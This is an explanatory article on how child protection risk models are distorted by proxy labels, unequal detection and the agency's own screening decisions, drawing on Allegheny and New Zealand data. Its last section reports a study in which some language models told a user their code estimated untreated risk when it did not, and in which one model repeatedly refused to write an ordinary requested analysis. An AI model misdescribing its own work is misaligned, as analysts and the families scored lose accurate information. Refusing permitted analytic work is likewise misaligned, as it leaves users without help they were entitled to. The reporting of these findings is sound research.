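Many real inputs could work partly this way. Time on benefits and earlier contact with child protection, two of the strongest predictors in the New Zealand newborn model, may indicate hardship and danger, but they also indicate how many officials have had a chance to notice a problem. The New Zealand researchers also had health data, including mothers' mental health and siblings' hospital admissions for intentional injury. They left all of it out because it did not improve accuracy, which Keddell calls surprising. Admissions for intentional injury are rare and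 could not have raised the AUC much in any case. The researchers also measured accuracy against substantiated findings, so their test could not show whether the health data would have helped predict harm that the agency missed.

Developers often give a model every variable they have, expecting the algorithm to ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that an extra variable can improve predictions of a proxy while worsening predictions of the true outcome. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the variables already in the model and Z the one a developer might add. The simple model predicts E[Y′ | X], the average of the proxy among cases with the same X, and the complex model predicts E[Y′ | X, Z]. If

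Cov(E[Y′ | X, Z], Y | X) ≤ 0,

the simple model's mean squared error against Y is no larger than the complex model's. In words, the condition is that among cases with the same X, higher predictions from the complex model do not go with higher values of the true outcome.

The proof works because adding Z spreads the predictions out, which increases squared error unless they also move towards the true outcome. The condition guarantees that on average they do not. If the complex model is linear in Z, a simpler test is that Z should be left out when, among cases with the same X, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse.

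In the researchers' main example, two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again, but has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record where there are more police. They may therefore be less likely to commit another crime.

The same thing could happen with child protection reports. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 families have frequent contact with services and 1,000 have little. In each group, 10% of families are dangerous to a child and remain so the following year. Each year, people report 60% of the dangerous families and 20% of the safe ones in the first group, compared with 30% and 5% in the second. The table follows the families reported in the first year.

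| | Frequent contact | Little contact |
|---|---|---|
| Families reported in the first year | 240 | 75 |
| Dangerous families among them | 60 (25%) | 30 (40%) |
| Families reported again in the second year | 72 (30%) | 11 (15%) |

Among families already reported, frequent contact doubles the chance of another report but is associated with less danger. A model without contact as a variable would give all 315 families the same score, so its AUC would be 50% for both outcomes. Adding contact would raise the AUC for further reports to 57%, which the agency could see in its records. It would also lower the AUC for danger to 43%, which is worse than guessing, but the records would not show this.

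Agencies should not necessarily remove every variable related to poverty or services. A developer can calculate a variable's correlation with the proxy, but usually has to assume its correlation with the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show why this matters using 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, where they had data on rearrests but had to simulate reoffending. Leaving out the area's level of policing improved predictions when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere. It worsened predictions when they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. They also found that using fewer variables helped in health data where the true outcome was available.

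If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, giving a model more information generally helps. Poverty probably puts children in more danger, so removing time on benefits could make a model worse. There is less reason to keep a variable that has no obvious connection with danger, such as which office serves the family's address.

### How scores can affect later labels

Unequal detection can continue after an agency starts using a model. A high score leads to an investigation, the investigator finds something that would have gone unnoticed in another family, and the finding enters the data for the next version of the model. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes between feedback loops in which a decision determines what data a later model receives and those in which the decision changes the outcome itself. An example of the second kind is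 charging a risky borrower more interest, which may make default more likely. Both kinds can occur in child protection, since an investigation can reveal harm and can also lead to services that prevent it.

Suppose that in the example of Groups A and B, doubling investigations doubles both detection and false findings. If the agency divides its investigations in proportion to recorded risk, Group A receives twice as many as Group B. The next year's recorded rates are again 5.8% and 2.9%, and the gap persists indefinitely even though the two groups suffer the same harm.

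If the agency instead moves a quarter of Group B's investigations to Group A because of Group A's higher scores, detection becomes 45% in Group A and 15% in Group B. The recorded rates become 6.5% and 2.2%, so Group A now appears three times as risky as Group B. The agency still records 87 findings in total, and 69% are still correct in each group, so nobody would notice the change from either figure.

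This loop operates only if scores change whom the agency investigates, investigations affect the label, and developers retrain the model on the new records. When the label is further reports, investigations affect it less, because people outside the agency make most reports. A loop can also leave some families less visible. Keddell quotes Pierse, a critic of the New Zealand model, who warned that it might encourage less observation of some communities. Shlonsky, one of the model's more favourable reviewers, was also concerned that such a tool "perpetuates the current system".

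Unequal detection does not make a wider racial gap inevitable. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that the racial gap in screening narrowed after Allegheny introduced its tool, which Vaithianathan had helped to develop. A model can reduce one source of unequal treatment, such as inconsistent screening, even if it is trained on data affected by unequal detection before the call.

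### Surveys of harm outside agency files

The dispute over whether detection really differs is mainly about race in the United States. *Systemically Neglected* (2025), a report by the US advocacy group Center for the Study of Social Policy, argues that the child welfare system has evolved to "surveil and punish" families of colour, and that vague definitions of maltreatment leave room for bias. Brett Drake, who proposed the harm and evidence model of substantiation, and several colleagues argue instead that Black children have more records mainly because they are exposed to more poverty and other risks.

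Both sides use the National Incidence Study (NIS), a periodic federal survey that tries to count maltreated children whether or not anyone has reported them. In a sample of counties, child protection staff and "sentinels" such as teachers, police and medical staff provide data on the maltreated children they know about. Researchers remove duplicates and apply the same definitions everywhere. The "harm standard" counts children who have already suffered demonstrable harm, and the broader "endangerment standard" adds those whom maltreatment has put at risk. *NIS interpretations* (Drake and Jonson-Reid, 2010) gives the results under the endangerment standard, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

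| Survey | Counties | White children per 1,000 | Black children per 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS-2 (1986) | 29 | 19.4 (13.9–25.0) | 36.2 (20.0–52.5) | 1.87 |
| NIS-3 (1993) | 42 | 36.5 (21.9–51.1) | 55.0 (33.6–76.3) | 1.51 |
| NIS-4 (2006) | 122 | 28.6 (24.4–32.7) | 49.6 (39.3–59.9) | 1.73 |

NIS-3 reported "no race differences in maltreatment incidence". Officials in Washington state and Oregon then told the public that national studies showed equal rates of abuse across races. Since agencies recorded Black children as victims far more often, equal rates would have implied a large bias in reporting or investigation.

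Drake and Jonson-Reid point out that each early survey estimated a higher rate for Black children, but the samples were too small for the difference to be statistically significant, so the surveys had not shown that the rates were equal. NIS-4 used more counties and found a significant difference. Its researchers attributed the change partly to a growing income gap between Black and white families, but they had not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting for it reduces the growth in the gap from 43.5% to 4.5%.

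In 2006, agencies recorded 19.8 victims per 1,000 Black children and 10.7 per 1,000 white children, a ratio of 1.85. Drake and Jonson-Reid conclude that we cannot infer systematic racial bias in reporting from the national data, because this ratio is so close to the NIS-4 ratio of 1.73. If every recorded victim was truly maltreated, dividing the recorded rates by the NIS-4 rates shows that agencies detected 40% of maltreated Black children and 37% of maltreated white children.

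That is good evidence that the surveys do not prove bias, but it does not show that detection is equal. The published intervals imply that the true NIS-4 ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.2, so detection could be nearly 40% higher for Black children than for white children, or about 17% lower.

Mumpower and McClelland (2014) used the same survey in *A signal detection theory analysis of racial and ethnic disproportionality* and reached a very different result. They extended a 2010 study by Mumpower, which compared the number of children referred to agencies with estimates of how many were maltreated. To compare groups, they combined California's 2010 records with national NIS-4 rates. The table gives figures per 1,000 children under the endangerment standard, except in the last two rows.

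| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 116.7 | 47.6 | 39.6 |
| Referred and substantiated | 22.6 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| Maltreated (NIS-4) | 49.6 | 30.2 | 28.6 |
| Maltreated but not detected | 27.0 | 20.6 | 21.2 |
| Share of maltreated children detected | 46% | 32% | 26% |
| Share of referrals substantiated | 19% | 20% | 19% |

These figures resemble the example of Groups A and B. Detection is much higher for Black children than for white children, but agencies substantiate the same share of referrals for both groups. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a system tells real cases from false alarms and how readily it raises an alarm. By this analysis, the California system was about equally good at recognizing maltreatment in Black and white children, but it had a lower threshold for referring Black children.

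A lower threshold finds more real cases and produces more false positives. Keddell cites the 2010 study as showing that Black children had more false negatives as well as more false positives. That is true per 1,000 children in each group, since the system missed 27.0 Black children and 21.2 white children. But maltreated white children were more likely to go undetected. The system missed 74% of them, compared with 54% of maltreated Black children.

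The weak point is that the comparison combines national prevalence with one state's records. Detection of Black children in California would be as low as that of white children only if about 87 in every 1,000 Black children had been maltreated. This is far above the top of the national interval, so sampling error in the survey is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But California could differ from the rest of the country, and the survey has no state estimates. The gap almost disappears when national records are used instead. A model that used them would overstate Black children's relative risk by about 7%, while the California figures imply an overstatement of about 76%.

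Mumpower and McClelland also count every substantiated referral as maltreatment and every unsubstantiated one as a false alarm, although substantiation depends partly on the strength of the evidence. Under the stricter harm standard, they estimate that the system detected 94% of maltreated Black children. This figure is hard to believe. It probably results from their still counting all substantiated cases as detected, including those in which a child was only at risk.

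Both analyses also depend on what sentinels notice. The NIS can capture cases that a teacher recognized but did not report, but it misses abuse that no professional noticed. If teachers and police notice harm more readily in Black children, the survey will have the same bias as the agency's records, and dividing one by the other would hide much of it. Child protection staff also contribute to the survey, so the two sources are not fully independent.

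### Doctors' decisions to test and report

Hospital studies come closer to comparing responses to the same injury. *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine* summarizes several. Lane and others found that, among children with fractures, Black and Latino children were eight times as likely as white children to have a skeletal survey, a set of X-rays used to look for other injuries, and four times as likely to be reported. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for insurance and the likelihood that the injury was abusive.

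Wood and others studied infants with traumatic brain injuries admitted to 39 hospitals. Doctors ordered skeletal surveys for 84% of the Black infants and 67.8% of the white infants. In a study at 18 intensive care sites, Hymel and others found that doctors were twice as likely to evaluate and report minority children with head injuries as other children with head injuries, and the gap was widest among patients whose estimated risk of abuse was low.

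Extra testing can raise both d and f in the formula. A skeletal survey may reveal an old fracture that doctors would otherwise miss, but an ambiguous result may lead them to report an innocent family. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that doctors report potential abuse more readily when a child is Black and overlook abuse more often when a child is white. Closer attention to Black children may therefore produce some false reports but also protect some children whose abuse doctors would have missed had the children been white.

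Experiments with written cases have given less consistent results. *Racial Bias in Child Protection?* (Drake, Jolley and colleagues, 2011) mentions one that found some racial bias among physicians but none among nurses, and another study that found disparities only among patients with private insurance. The hospital studies are more realistic, but adjusting for the likelihood of abuse may not capture everything the doctor saw or heard. They also concern serious injuries, whereas most recorded maltreatment is neglect and medical staff make only a minority of reports. They are good evidence of unequal detection in hospitals, but they cannot show how much of the national gap it explains.

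### Comparing records with infant deaths and births

Drake and colleagues tried to avoid the detection problem by comparing maltreatment records with events that nearly always enter official statistics. They contrasted two explanations for the higher recorded rate of maltreatment among Black children. In the "risk model", greater exposure to poverty causes more maltreatment, which the records reflect. In the "bias model", cultural protections offset the effect of the extra poverty, so actual rates are equal and bias inflates the recorded rate. They reasoned that protections strong enough to prevent neglect should also reduce infant deaths and premature births.

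| Measure | Black rate ÷ white rate | Hispanic rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|
| Families below the poverty line | 2.87 | 2.70 |
| Infant deaths | 2.37 | 1.05 |
| Low birth weight | 1.92 | 0.96 |
| Very premature birth | 2.56 | 1.13 |
| Sudden infant death syndrome | 1.79 | 0.51 |
| Official maltreatment victims | 1.84 | 1.13 |

For Black children, the ratio for maltreatment is lower than most of the other ratios, whereas a large bias against them should make it higher. The Hispanic figures are also persuasive, because if people reported poor families regardless of danger, Hispanic children should have had high rates of recorded maltreatment. Instead, their rates of recorded maltreatment, infant death and low birth weight were all close to those of white children. Researchers call this combination of high poverty and relatively good outcomes the Hispanic paradox.

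The argument still depends on the ratio for actual maltreatment being similar to the ratio for infant health. Drake and colleagues acknowledge this and call it "a leap worth taking". But premature birth has causes, such as the quality of medical care, that have little to do with how parents treat a child. The result also depends on which health outcome is used for comparison. If the ratio for actual maltreatment matched the ratio for sudden infant deaths, detection would be about 3% higher for Black children than for white children. If it matched the ratio for accidental suffocation and strangulation, which is 2.97, detection would be 38% lower for Black children. The test is evidence against a very large bias in one direction, but it is too coarse to establish that detection is equal.

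A similar comparison for Māori children gave a less clear result. New Zealand has no national incidence study, so Cram and colleagues (2015) compared Māori children's contact with child protection with their rates of other poor outcomes. According to Keddell, the two did not necessarily change together over time. Bias is one possible reason, but Cram and colleagues also considered colonial history, the preventive health services available to Māori and differences in cultural values. The method cannot show whether detection changed or the other outcomes were poor substitutes for maltreatment, even when the trends agree.

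In *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting, Substantiation and Placement*, Drake, Jones and colleagues (2023) repeated the US comparison with data from 2005 to 2019. Black children were less than twice as likely as white children to be reported. This gap was smaller than the gaps in poverty, single parenthood, teenage births, adult education and most measures of harm to children. The researchers conclude that the data provide no evidence of over-reporting specific to Black children, but acknowledge that the true rate of maltreatment cannot be observed.

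They also compared what happened to Black and white children after a report. Adjusted for age, sex, type of maltreatment, source of the report and local income, Black children's odds of a substantiated finding were 0.99 times those of white children in 2007 and 0.82 times in 2017. Their odds of placement in care were 1.21 times those of white children in 2007 and 0.78 times in 2017. These results count against the idea that agencies add further bias against Black children at each step, at least on average.

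The lower odds of substantiation for reported Black families do not rule out bias in reporting. If people reported Black families on weaker grounds, investigators who judged every case fairly would substantiate a smaller share of those reports. The lower odds could also mean that investigators miss more real harm among Black children, and the records cannot separate these explanations. Economists have tried to estimate the "unwarranted" part of the racial gap by comparing children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Rittenhouse and colleagues take that work as evidence that discrimination explains some of the gap, even if differences in risk are probably the main cause.

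### What adjusting for poverty can show

*Understanding Black-White Disparities in Illinois Child Welfare* (2026) compared report rates across small areas in 2021. There were 98.5 reports per 1,000 Black children and 51.2 per 1,000 white children. After adjusting only for the grouping of children by area, the researchers found a gap of 44.5 per 1,000. When they also adjusted for local poverty and single-parent families, the gap fell to 1.3 and was no longer statistically significant. In areas with at least 300 children from the relevant group, the adjusted rate was 7.3 per 1,000 lower for Black children. The researchers concluded that neighbourhood disadvantage fully explained the gap and that the results gave no empirical support to the claim that reporting is racially biased.

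This is evidence against a large racial difference in reporting among children in similarly poor areas. But in the formula, poverty can raise the recorded rate through p, because hardship puts children in danger, or through d and f, because poor families see more police officers, benefit staff and social workers. A regression that uses recorded reports as its outcome cannot distinguish these routes. If people watched all poor families more closely, whatever their race, Black children would still have more records for the same harm, because a larger share of them are poor. Adjusting for poverty would remove that difference from the results.

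*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Child Abuse Identification and Inpatient Treatment* cites research in which economically insecure children suffered three to nine times as much maltreatment as others. Closer observation may explain part of a gap this large, but real danger probably explains much of it. Keddell similarly accepts that poverty increases the risk of abuse but argues that child protection records overstate the difference between poor children and others.

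A more direct way to test the effect of observation is to look at who makes the reports. Some researchers had claimed that working with mental health or social service professionals inflates a family's reports by half or more. In *Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment: A Tempest in a Teapot*, Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim (2017) used national data on 825,763 cases and more detailed regional data on 7,185 cases to count repeat reports that came only from such professionals. Closer observation by service providers might explain a new report if nobody else reported the family again. Drake and colleagues regard the problem as minor.

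Their method estimates an upper limit for one kind of surveillance, the extra reports from professionals who are helping a family after an earlier report. It does not measure how closely police, schools or hospitals watch poor families, or whether people were more willing to make the first report. Palmer and colleagues add that a teacher cannot normally see a doctor's earlier report, so people in different systems cannot all be reacting to the same agency record, though they may all be reacting to visible poverty.

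Researchers can also compare parents known to the agency with similar parents who are not. Rodriguez and Silvia (2022), in *Psychometric Evidence for Indirect Assessment of Child Abuse Risk*, tested 38 Alabama mothers whom child protective services had identified for maltreatment. They matched each one with two other mothers by race, age, income, education and use of public assistance. The mothers watched film clips and stopped them when they thought a scene had become abusive, tried to solve an impossible computer maze while a child screamed, and completed other tasks and questionnaires. The groups differed on only one measure, the Child Abuse Potential Inventory, which covers distress and rigidity.

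Larger differences might be expected if agency contact depended mainly on how likely a parent was to abuse a child, but a sample of 38 mothers is too small to rule out moderate differences. Some of the mothers had come through parent training programmes, which might have improved their answers, and the tasks measure attitudes and reactions that only partly predict abuse. The study suggests that a record of maltreatment does little to distinguish similar mothers on these measures, but it does not show that the recorded findings were wrong.

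Evidence about average racial differences in detection covers only part of the problem for a risk model. The Allegheny tool does not use race, but it uses families' earlier contact with public agencies. Even if detection were equal for Black and white children overall, it could differ greatly between a family that sees a social worker every week and an equally dangerous family that has no contact with services. None of these studies measures that difference.

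## Outcomes that depend on the agency's own decision

Unequal detection would distort the records even if an agency only observed families. But agencies also act on reports, and their actions affect the outcomes that a model later learns from.

Sometimes the agency's decision determines whether there is an outcome to record. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. If staff screen out a report, nobody investigates it, so it cannot lead to a substantiated finding. The finding is then missing, but a data set may record it as 0, the same as a negative finding.

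In other cases the outcome is on file, but the agency's own decision changed it, a problem called decision dependency. Suppose staff investigate a report, a support worker helps the mother leave a violent partner, and nobody reports the family again. The file correctly shows no further report, but a screener cannot learn from it what would have happened if staff had screened the report out. An agency could fill in some missing findings by investigating a sample of the reports it would normally close, but it could never observe the same family both with and without an investigation.

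### Allegheny's outcomes by screening decision

The developers of the first Allegheny tool compared what happened to children after each screening decision, using figures from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services for March 2010 to April 2014. The figures cover the less serious category of report, which staff may screen out.

| Staff decision | Further report within two years | Removal within two years |
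|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 45% | 13% |
| Screened out | 53% | 5% |
| All children | 49% | 9% |

Screened-out children look riskier than screened-in children if the label is a further report, but less than half as risky if the label is removal.

Staff presumably screened in the more worrying reports, so without intervention those children might have been reported again more often than the others. Their lower rate of further reports suggests that investigations and services prevented some calls, though it could also be lower because children in foster care were no longer at home for anyone to report. The gap in removals probably arises partly because staff picked out the families in most danger and partly because a removal normally follows an investigation. Most of the screened-out children who entered care presumably did so only after someone called again and staff screened in the new report,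 so the 5% depends on later decisions as well as on the families.

It is also unclear which pattern of removals an agency should want. The developers reasoned that if investigations prevent removals, the removal rate should be lower among screened-in children. If many removals are inevitable, a higher rate among screened-in children would show that staff had found the right families. The table is consistent with the second account, but also with investigations leading to removals that would not otherwise have happened.

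### Separate models for each decision

The developers could not measure what they called latent risk, the chance of future harm if the agency took no action. Developers of hospital readmission models can avoid this problem by using data on patients who received no services after discharge.

As a substitute, the Allegheny team conditioned each model on the screening decision. If X is the information on file and T is the decision (1 for screened in, 0 for screened out), the two models estimated

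P(further report | X, T = 0) and P(removal | X, T = 1).

Fitting two separate models avoids the most basic mistake, which would be to pool the children and count the effect of an investigation as a characteristic of the family. But the county then applied both models to every new report before deciding how to respond.

The re-referral model was trained on families that staff did not investigate, so its score for a family they would normally investigate is an extrapolation. The problem was probably worst for young children. Before the county introduced the tool, staff could not screen out a report involving a child aged six or younger without first making a field visit. The young children in the training data therefore came mostly from families that a worker had visited and decided not to investigate. A new report about a toddler might match one of these cases on file, but nobody has visited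 the home yet, so the score could underestimate the danger to the child.

Conditioning also accounts only for the first decision. Over the next two years, a screened-in family may accept services that prevent a removal. The label is then 0, and the model learns to score similar families as low risk, although they may be the ones who most need an investigation.

The removal model is also limited because it estimates only what will happen if the agency investigates. A screener deciding whether to investigate also needs to know what will happen if the agency does not. The re-referral model was meant to estimate that, although its label was weak. After the county dropped that model in 2018, the tool had no score for screening out.

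### Risk without intervention

Statisticians write Y(0) for the outcome that would follow if staff screened a report out and Y(1) for the outcome if they screened it in. Only one of the two ever happens. The average of Y(0) among cases with the same information on file is

E[Y(0) | X],

which for a yes-or-no outcome is the risk without intervention. A counterfactual risk model tries to estimate this quantity. A model trained on all past cases instead estimates the recorded risk, E[Y | X], which is a mixture:

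E[Y | X] = (1 − π) × (rate among cases left alone) + π × (rate among cases investigated),

where π is the share of those cases that staff investigated.

Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 families. In Group A, 60% of families would have a further report if left alone but only 10% if helped, and the agency has helped 80% of them. In Group B, 30% would have a further report whether or not the agency helped, and the agency has left them alone.

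| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if left alone | 60% | 30% |
| Risk if helped | 10% | 30% |
| Families helped | 800 | 0 |
| Further reports, families left alone | 120 | 300 |
| Further reports, families helped | 80 | 0 |
| Recorded risk | 20% | 30% |

A model trained on these records would rank Group B above Group A. If the agency followed the scores and moved all 800 places to Group B, 600 families in Group A and the same 300 in Group B would have a further report, raising the total from 500 to 900. The model would have an AUC of 57% against the original records, but 35% against what would happen if the agency did not intervene with any family.

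This example is deliberately extreme. Under ignorability (explained below), recorded risk is lower than risk without intervention by π times the reduction in risk that an investigation achieves. If that product were the same for every family, all the scores would be too low by the same amount and the ranking would not change. The ranking changes when the agency helps some families much more often, or much more effectively, than others.

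Estimates for Allegheny suggest a smaller average effect. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) estimates that the risk of a further report within six months would be 30% if staff screened out every case and 20% if they screened in every case. Staff investigated about half, and the recorded rate was 25%. An average gap of five percentage points between the recorded rate and either estimate would mainly reorder families with similar risks. A reversal as large as the one between Groups A and B would occur only if certain families received most of the benefit of being screened in, which the averages don't rule out.

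### Estimating an outcome that did not happen

To estimate what would have happened to investigated families without an investigation, a developer has to use the outcomes of similar families that staff did not investigate. The estimate is valid only under certain assumptions.

Ignorability means that, among cases with the same information on file, the decision to investigate is unrelated to what would have happened otherwise. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova explain in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* that, in practice, developers need data on every factor that affects both the decision and the outcome. A hotline worker may hear fear in a caller's voice that never appears in the data.

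Suppose 100 families have identical files. In 50 of them the caller sounds frightened, and half of these families would have a further report if left alone. In the other 50, only 20% would. Staff investigate 40 of the first 50 and 10 of the others. Of the 50 families left alone, 13 have a further report, so the developer estimates a risk of 26%. If all 100 families had been left alone, the figure would have been 35%. The developer cannot discover the error from the records, because they don't show what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation.

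Overlap means that every kind of case had some chance of not being investigated. Without it, there are no similar families to compare the investigated ones with. Allegheny's less serious reports seem to roughly meet this condition. When the developers applied the first tool's risk classes to past reports, they found that staff had screened in 24% of those in the lowest class and screened out 25% of those in the highest. Some combinations of facts within a class may still have always led to an investigation. State law requires the county to investigate the more serious category of reports, so that category has no overlap, and nobody can tell from the records what would happen if staff didn't investigate those families.

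The method also assumes that investigating one family does not affect another family's outcome. That seems reasonable for unrelated households, although an investigation takes up staff time that another family might have needed.

### A test on Allegheny's hotline calls

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) uses more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline to test how much the choice of target matters. Each call had over 1,000 variables, including the type of allegation and the worker's own ratings of risk and danger. The researchers thought ignorability might be a reasonable assumption because the data captured most of what screeners used.

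The study used a further report within six months as its outcome instead of removal, because removal is observed only for cases under investigation and so cannot show a child's risk without an investigation. The county's table shows that 5% of screened-out children were removed within two years, which is consistent with this because two years leaves time for a new report and an investigation.

The researchers trained two random forests. The standard model learned from every call, and the counterfactual model learned only from calls that staff had screened out. They then evaluated both models in three ways:

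- Against the recorded outcomes of all calls, the standard model looked better, and the counterfactual model seemed to overestimate risk.
- Against the outcomes of screened-out calls only, the two models looked about equally good.
- Against an estimate of what would have happened if staff had screened out every call, the counterfactual model ranked cases better and was well calibrated, while the standard model underestimated risk.

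The last evaluation used a technique called doubly robust estimation. For each call, the researchers calculated

s₀(X) + [(1 − T) / (1 − π(X))] × [Y − s₀(X)],

where s₀(X) is the estimated risk if screened out and π(X) is the estimated chance that staff would screen the call in. For a screened-in call, the second part is zero and only the estimated risk remains. For a screened-out call, the second part corrects the estimate using the actual outcome. The correction carries more weight if staff would usually have investigated such a case. At a 75% chance of being screened in, for example, it counts four times, because that call stands in for three similar ones that staff investigated. With enough data, the average is correct if either s₀ or π is correct, which is why the method is called doubly robust.

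In simulated data, where the researchers knew both potential outcomes, the doubly robust evaluation came closest to the truth, while comparison with recorded outcomes favoured the wrong model. But the simulation was designed to satisfy ignorability. On the real calls, the counterfactual model and the evaluation both depended on that assumption. If screeners acted on information missing from the data, the evaluation could overstate the counterfactual model's performance.

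Coston and colleagues therefore also compared the scores with later decisions by social workers. They expected estimated risk to be lowest for screened-out cases, higher for cases that staff investigated, higher still for those offered services, and highest for those in which staff placed the child in care. The counterfactual scores followed this order, but the standard model assigned more high scores to the screened-out group than to any other.

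They also tested how well each model predicted placement, which neither had used as a label. The standard model had an AUC of 48%, slightly worse than chance, and the counterfactual model had an AUC of 62%. If the agency had screened in the highest-scoring half of cases, the standard model would have included just over 50% of those that ended in placement, compared with 73% for the counterfactual model.

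This check does not need ignorability, but it assumes that social workers generally placed the children at most risk. A child in care is also less exposed to whatever prompted the first report, which may be one reason the standard model associated such cases with low risk. Even the better result is modest compared with the AUC of 76% for the first Allegheny tool's removal model, which was trained directly on removals. The comparison is good evidence that pooling investigated and uninvestigated cases can hide serious ones, but weaker evidence that the counterfactual model is accurate enough for an agency to use.

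The choice of target also affects tests of fairness. In the Allegheny data, staff were more likely to investigate cases involving Black children. The counterfactual model therefore appeared poorly calibrated by race when tested against recorded outcomes, but it was well calibrated for both Black and white children under the doubly robust evaluation.

In a simulation, adjusting a model's scores to equalize two groups' error rates against recorded outcomes made the model worse at detecting untreated risk in both groups. The groups had the same risk without intervention and benefited equally from it, but 71% of one group received help and only 40% of the other. Measured against outcomes without intervention, the average false-negative rate rose from 50% in both groups to 58% in the group that had received more help and 64% in the other. The researchers did not run this experiment on the Allegheny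 calls, where recorded outcomes and error rates were already balanced by race.

### When the decision also affects detection

A counterfactual model of further reports still predicts a proxy. An investigation can reduce harm while making any remaining harm more likely to be recorded. Suppose 20% of children in a group would suffer harm if left alone and 10% if investigated, and that harm is recorded for 30% of the harmed children left alone and 90% of those investigated. The recorded rates would be 6% and 9%, so investigation would appear to increase harm even though it halves the rate of harm. A model trained only on the children left alone would estimate their risk of harm at 6% instead of 20%.

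*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that corrects for both effects at once. It also reports evidence of the same problem in data on a US medical care programme that used patients' costs as a proxy for their medical needs. Among patients outside the programme, this proxy had a false-positive rate of 37% and a false-negative rate of 39%. Among those enrolled, the rates were 64% and 13%. Closer medical supervision would explain the difference, because it generates costs for people with few needs and reveals real illness.

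The method works with the records of one decision at a time, such as screening out. It gives more weight to cases that rarely received that decision, so that the sample resembles everyone the agency might score. It also changes the penalty for each prediction p. As before, d and f are the chances of a recorded outcome for a harmed and an unharmed child, but now for one decision only. If L₁ and L₀ are the ordinary penalties when the true outcome is 1 or 0, the new penalties are

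recorded outcome 1: [(1 − f)L₁ − (1 − d)L₀] / (d − f)

recorded outcome 0: [dL₀ − fL₁] / (d − f).

The new penalty may be wrong for any one child, but its average is L₁ over many harmed children and L₀ over many unharmed children, so the model learns as if it were trained on the true outcomes.

The researchers tested the method on 60,000 simulated cases. The table averages the results over five combinations of error rates. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model correctly predicted the true outcome without intervention.

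| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 53% |
| True outcomes, past decisions ignored | 61% |
| Correction for past decisions only | 65% |
| Both corrections, error rates estimated | 67% |
| Both corrections, error rates known | 74% |
| True outcomes without intervention | 77% |

Correcting both problems works much better than correcting only one, but most of the benefit depends on knowing the error rates. When the rates were estimated, correcting both was only two points better on average than correcting for past decisions alone, and it was worse in two of the five combinations.

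To estimate the rates, a developer needs outside information, such as the true average risk or a type of case known to have no risk. Guerdan and colleagues also tried assuming that some people were certain to have the outcome. This assumption failed in data from a health insurance lottery in Oregon, where the highest estimated risk was about 85%, and the corrected estimates became unreliable. They also ran a test on data from a job-training programme, but did not run any on child welfare records.

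The method would be harder still to apply to child protection, because it assumes that error rates are the same for every family that receives a given decision. Among families that staff screen out, those in regular contact with services probably have a higher d than the others. The researchers suggest combining their method with others that allow error rates to differ between groups, but a developer would then have to estimate more rates.

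### Language models as model builders

An analyst may choose between E[Y | X] and E[Y(0) | X] in a single line of code, and might now ask a language model to write it. Zhang and Coston tested whether code written by 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would use the right target in child welfare, healthcare and employment. For child welfare, they created 30,000 synthetic hotline records based on the Allegheny setting and gave each model ten sample rows and a description of the variables, which said that screened-in families had received an investigation and services. They asked each model to write code predicting further reports within six months, to "inform future screening decisions".

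The researchers counted code as correct if it estimated what the risk would be without an investigation. The code could do this by training only on screened-out cases, by including the screening decision as an input and setting it to "screened out" for every prediction, or by weighting the screened-out cases to represent everyone. The researchers sent each model seven versions of the request, 30 times each, and assessed the code without running it. The table gives the share of child welfare responses with correct code.

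| Guidance in the request | Six earlier models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 23% |
| How screening affects outcomes and when staff would use the score | 51% | 100% |
| The same, with a brief statement of the target | 56% | 99% |
| The same, with a full definition of the target | 68% | 100% |
| Target in mathematical notation, and the ignorability assumption | 93% | 100% |
| Instruction to train on screened-out cases | 99% | 100% |
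| Notation, assumption and instruction together | 99% | 100% |

Most of the 23% comes from Claude Opus 5.5, which produced correct code in 24 of 30 attempts without guidance. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 7 of 30, and the other three newer models in 3 of 90 combined. When given a plain description of how the agency would use the score, the newer models almost always produced correct code.

Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' responses explained that past screening decisions affected the outcomes but included code that did not correct for this. Most of these (63 of 86) warned that the predictions did not show what the risk would be without intervention. Some responses from the earlier models were more misleading. One used both screened-in and screened-out cases for training, then told the user that the result would rank children by the risk they would face if staff screened them out.

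The study had no human comparison group, so these results do not show that language models are worse at this than people. The request for a model of further reports did not specify under which decision, so code that predicted the recorded outcome met the literal request, but it would still give an agency the wrong score for its purpose. Correct code in this study means only that the method is valid if ignorability and overlap hold. Among correct child welfare responses to requests that simply specified training on screened-out cases, 4% from the earlier models and 36% from the newer models named any assumption of this kind.

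Another 44 child welfare responses, 43 of them from GPT-5.6 Sol, were refusals to build a model that scored individual children, and they included concerns about ranking families. The percentages exclude these responses.

A human analyst could catch a poor choice of target, but may tend to accept the software's suggestions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to evaluate a programme with the help of an AI coding agent. For each of several decisions, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour, without telling the participants. Participants chose the favoured option 86% of the time across four analytical decisions. Zhang and Coston give a figure of 92% for the choice of outcome measure.

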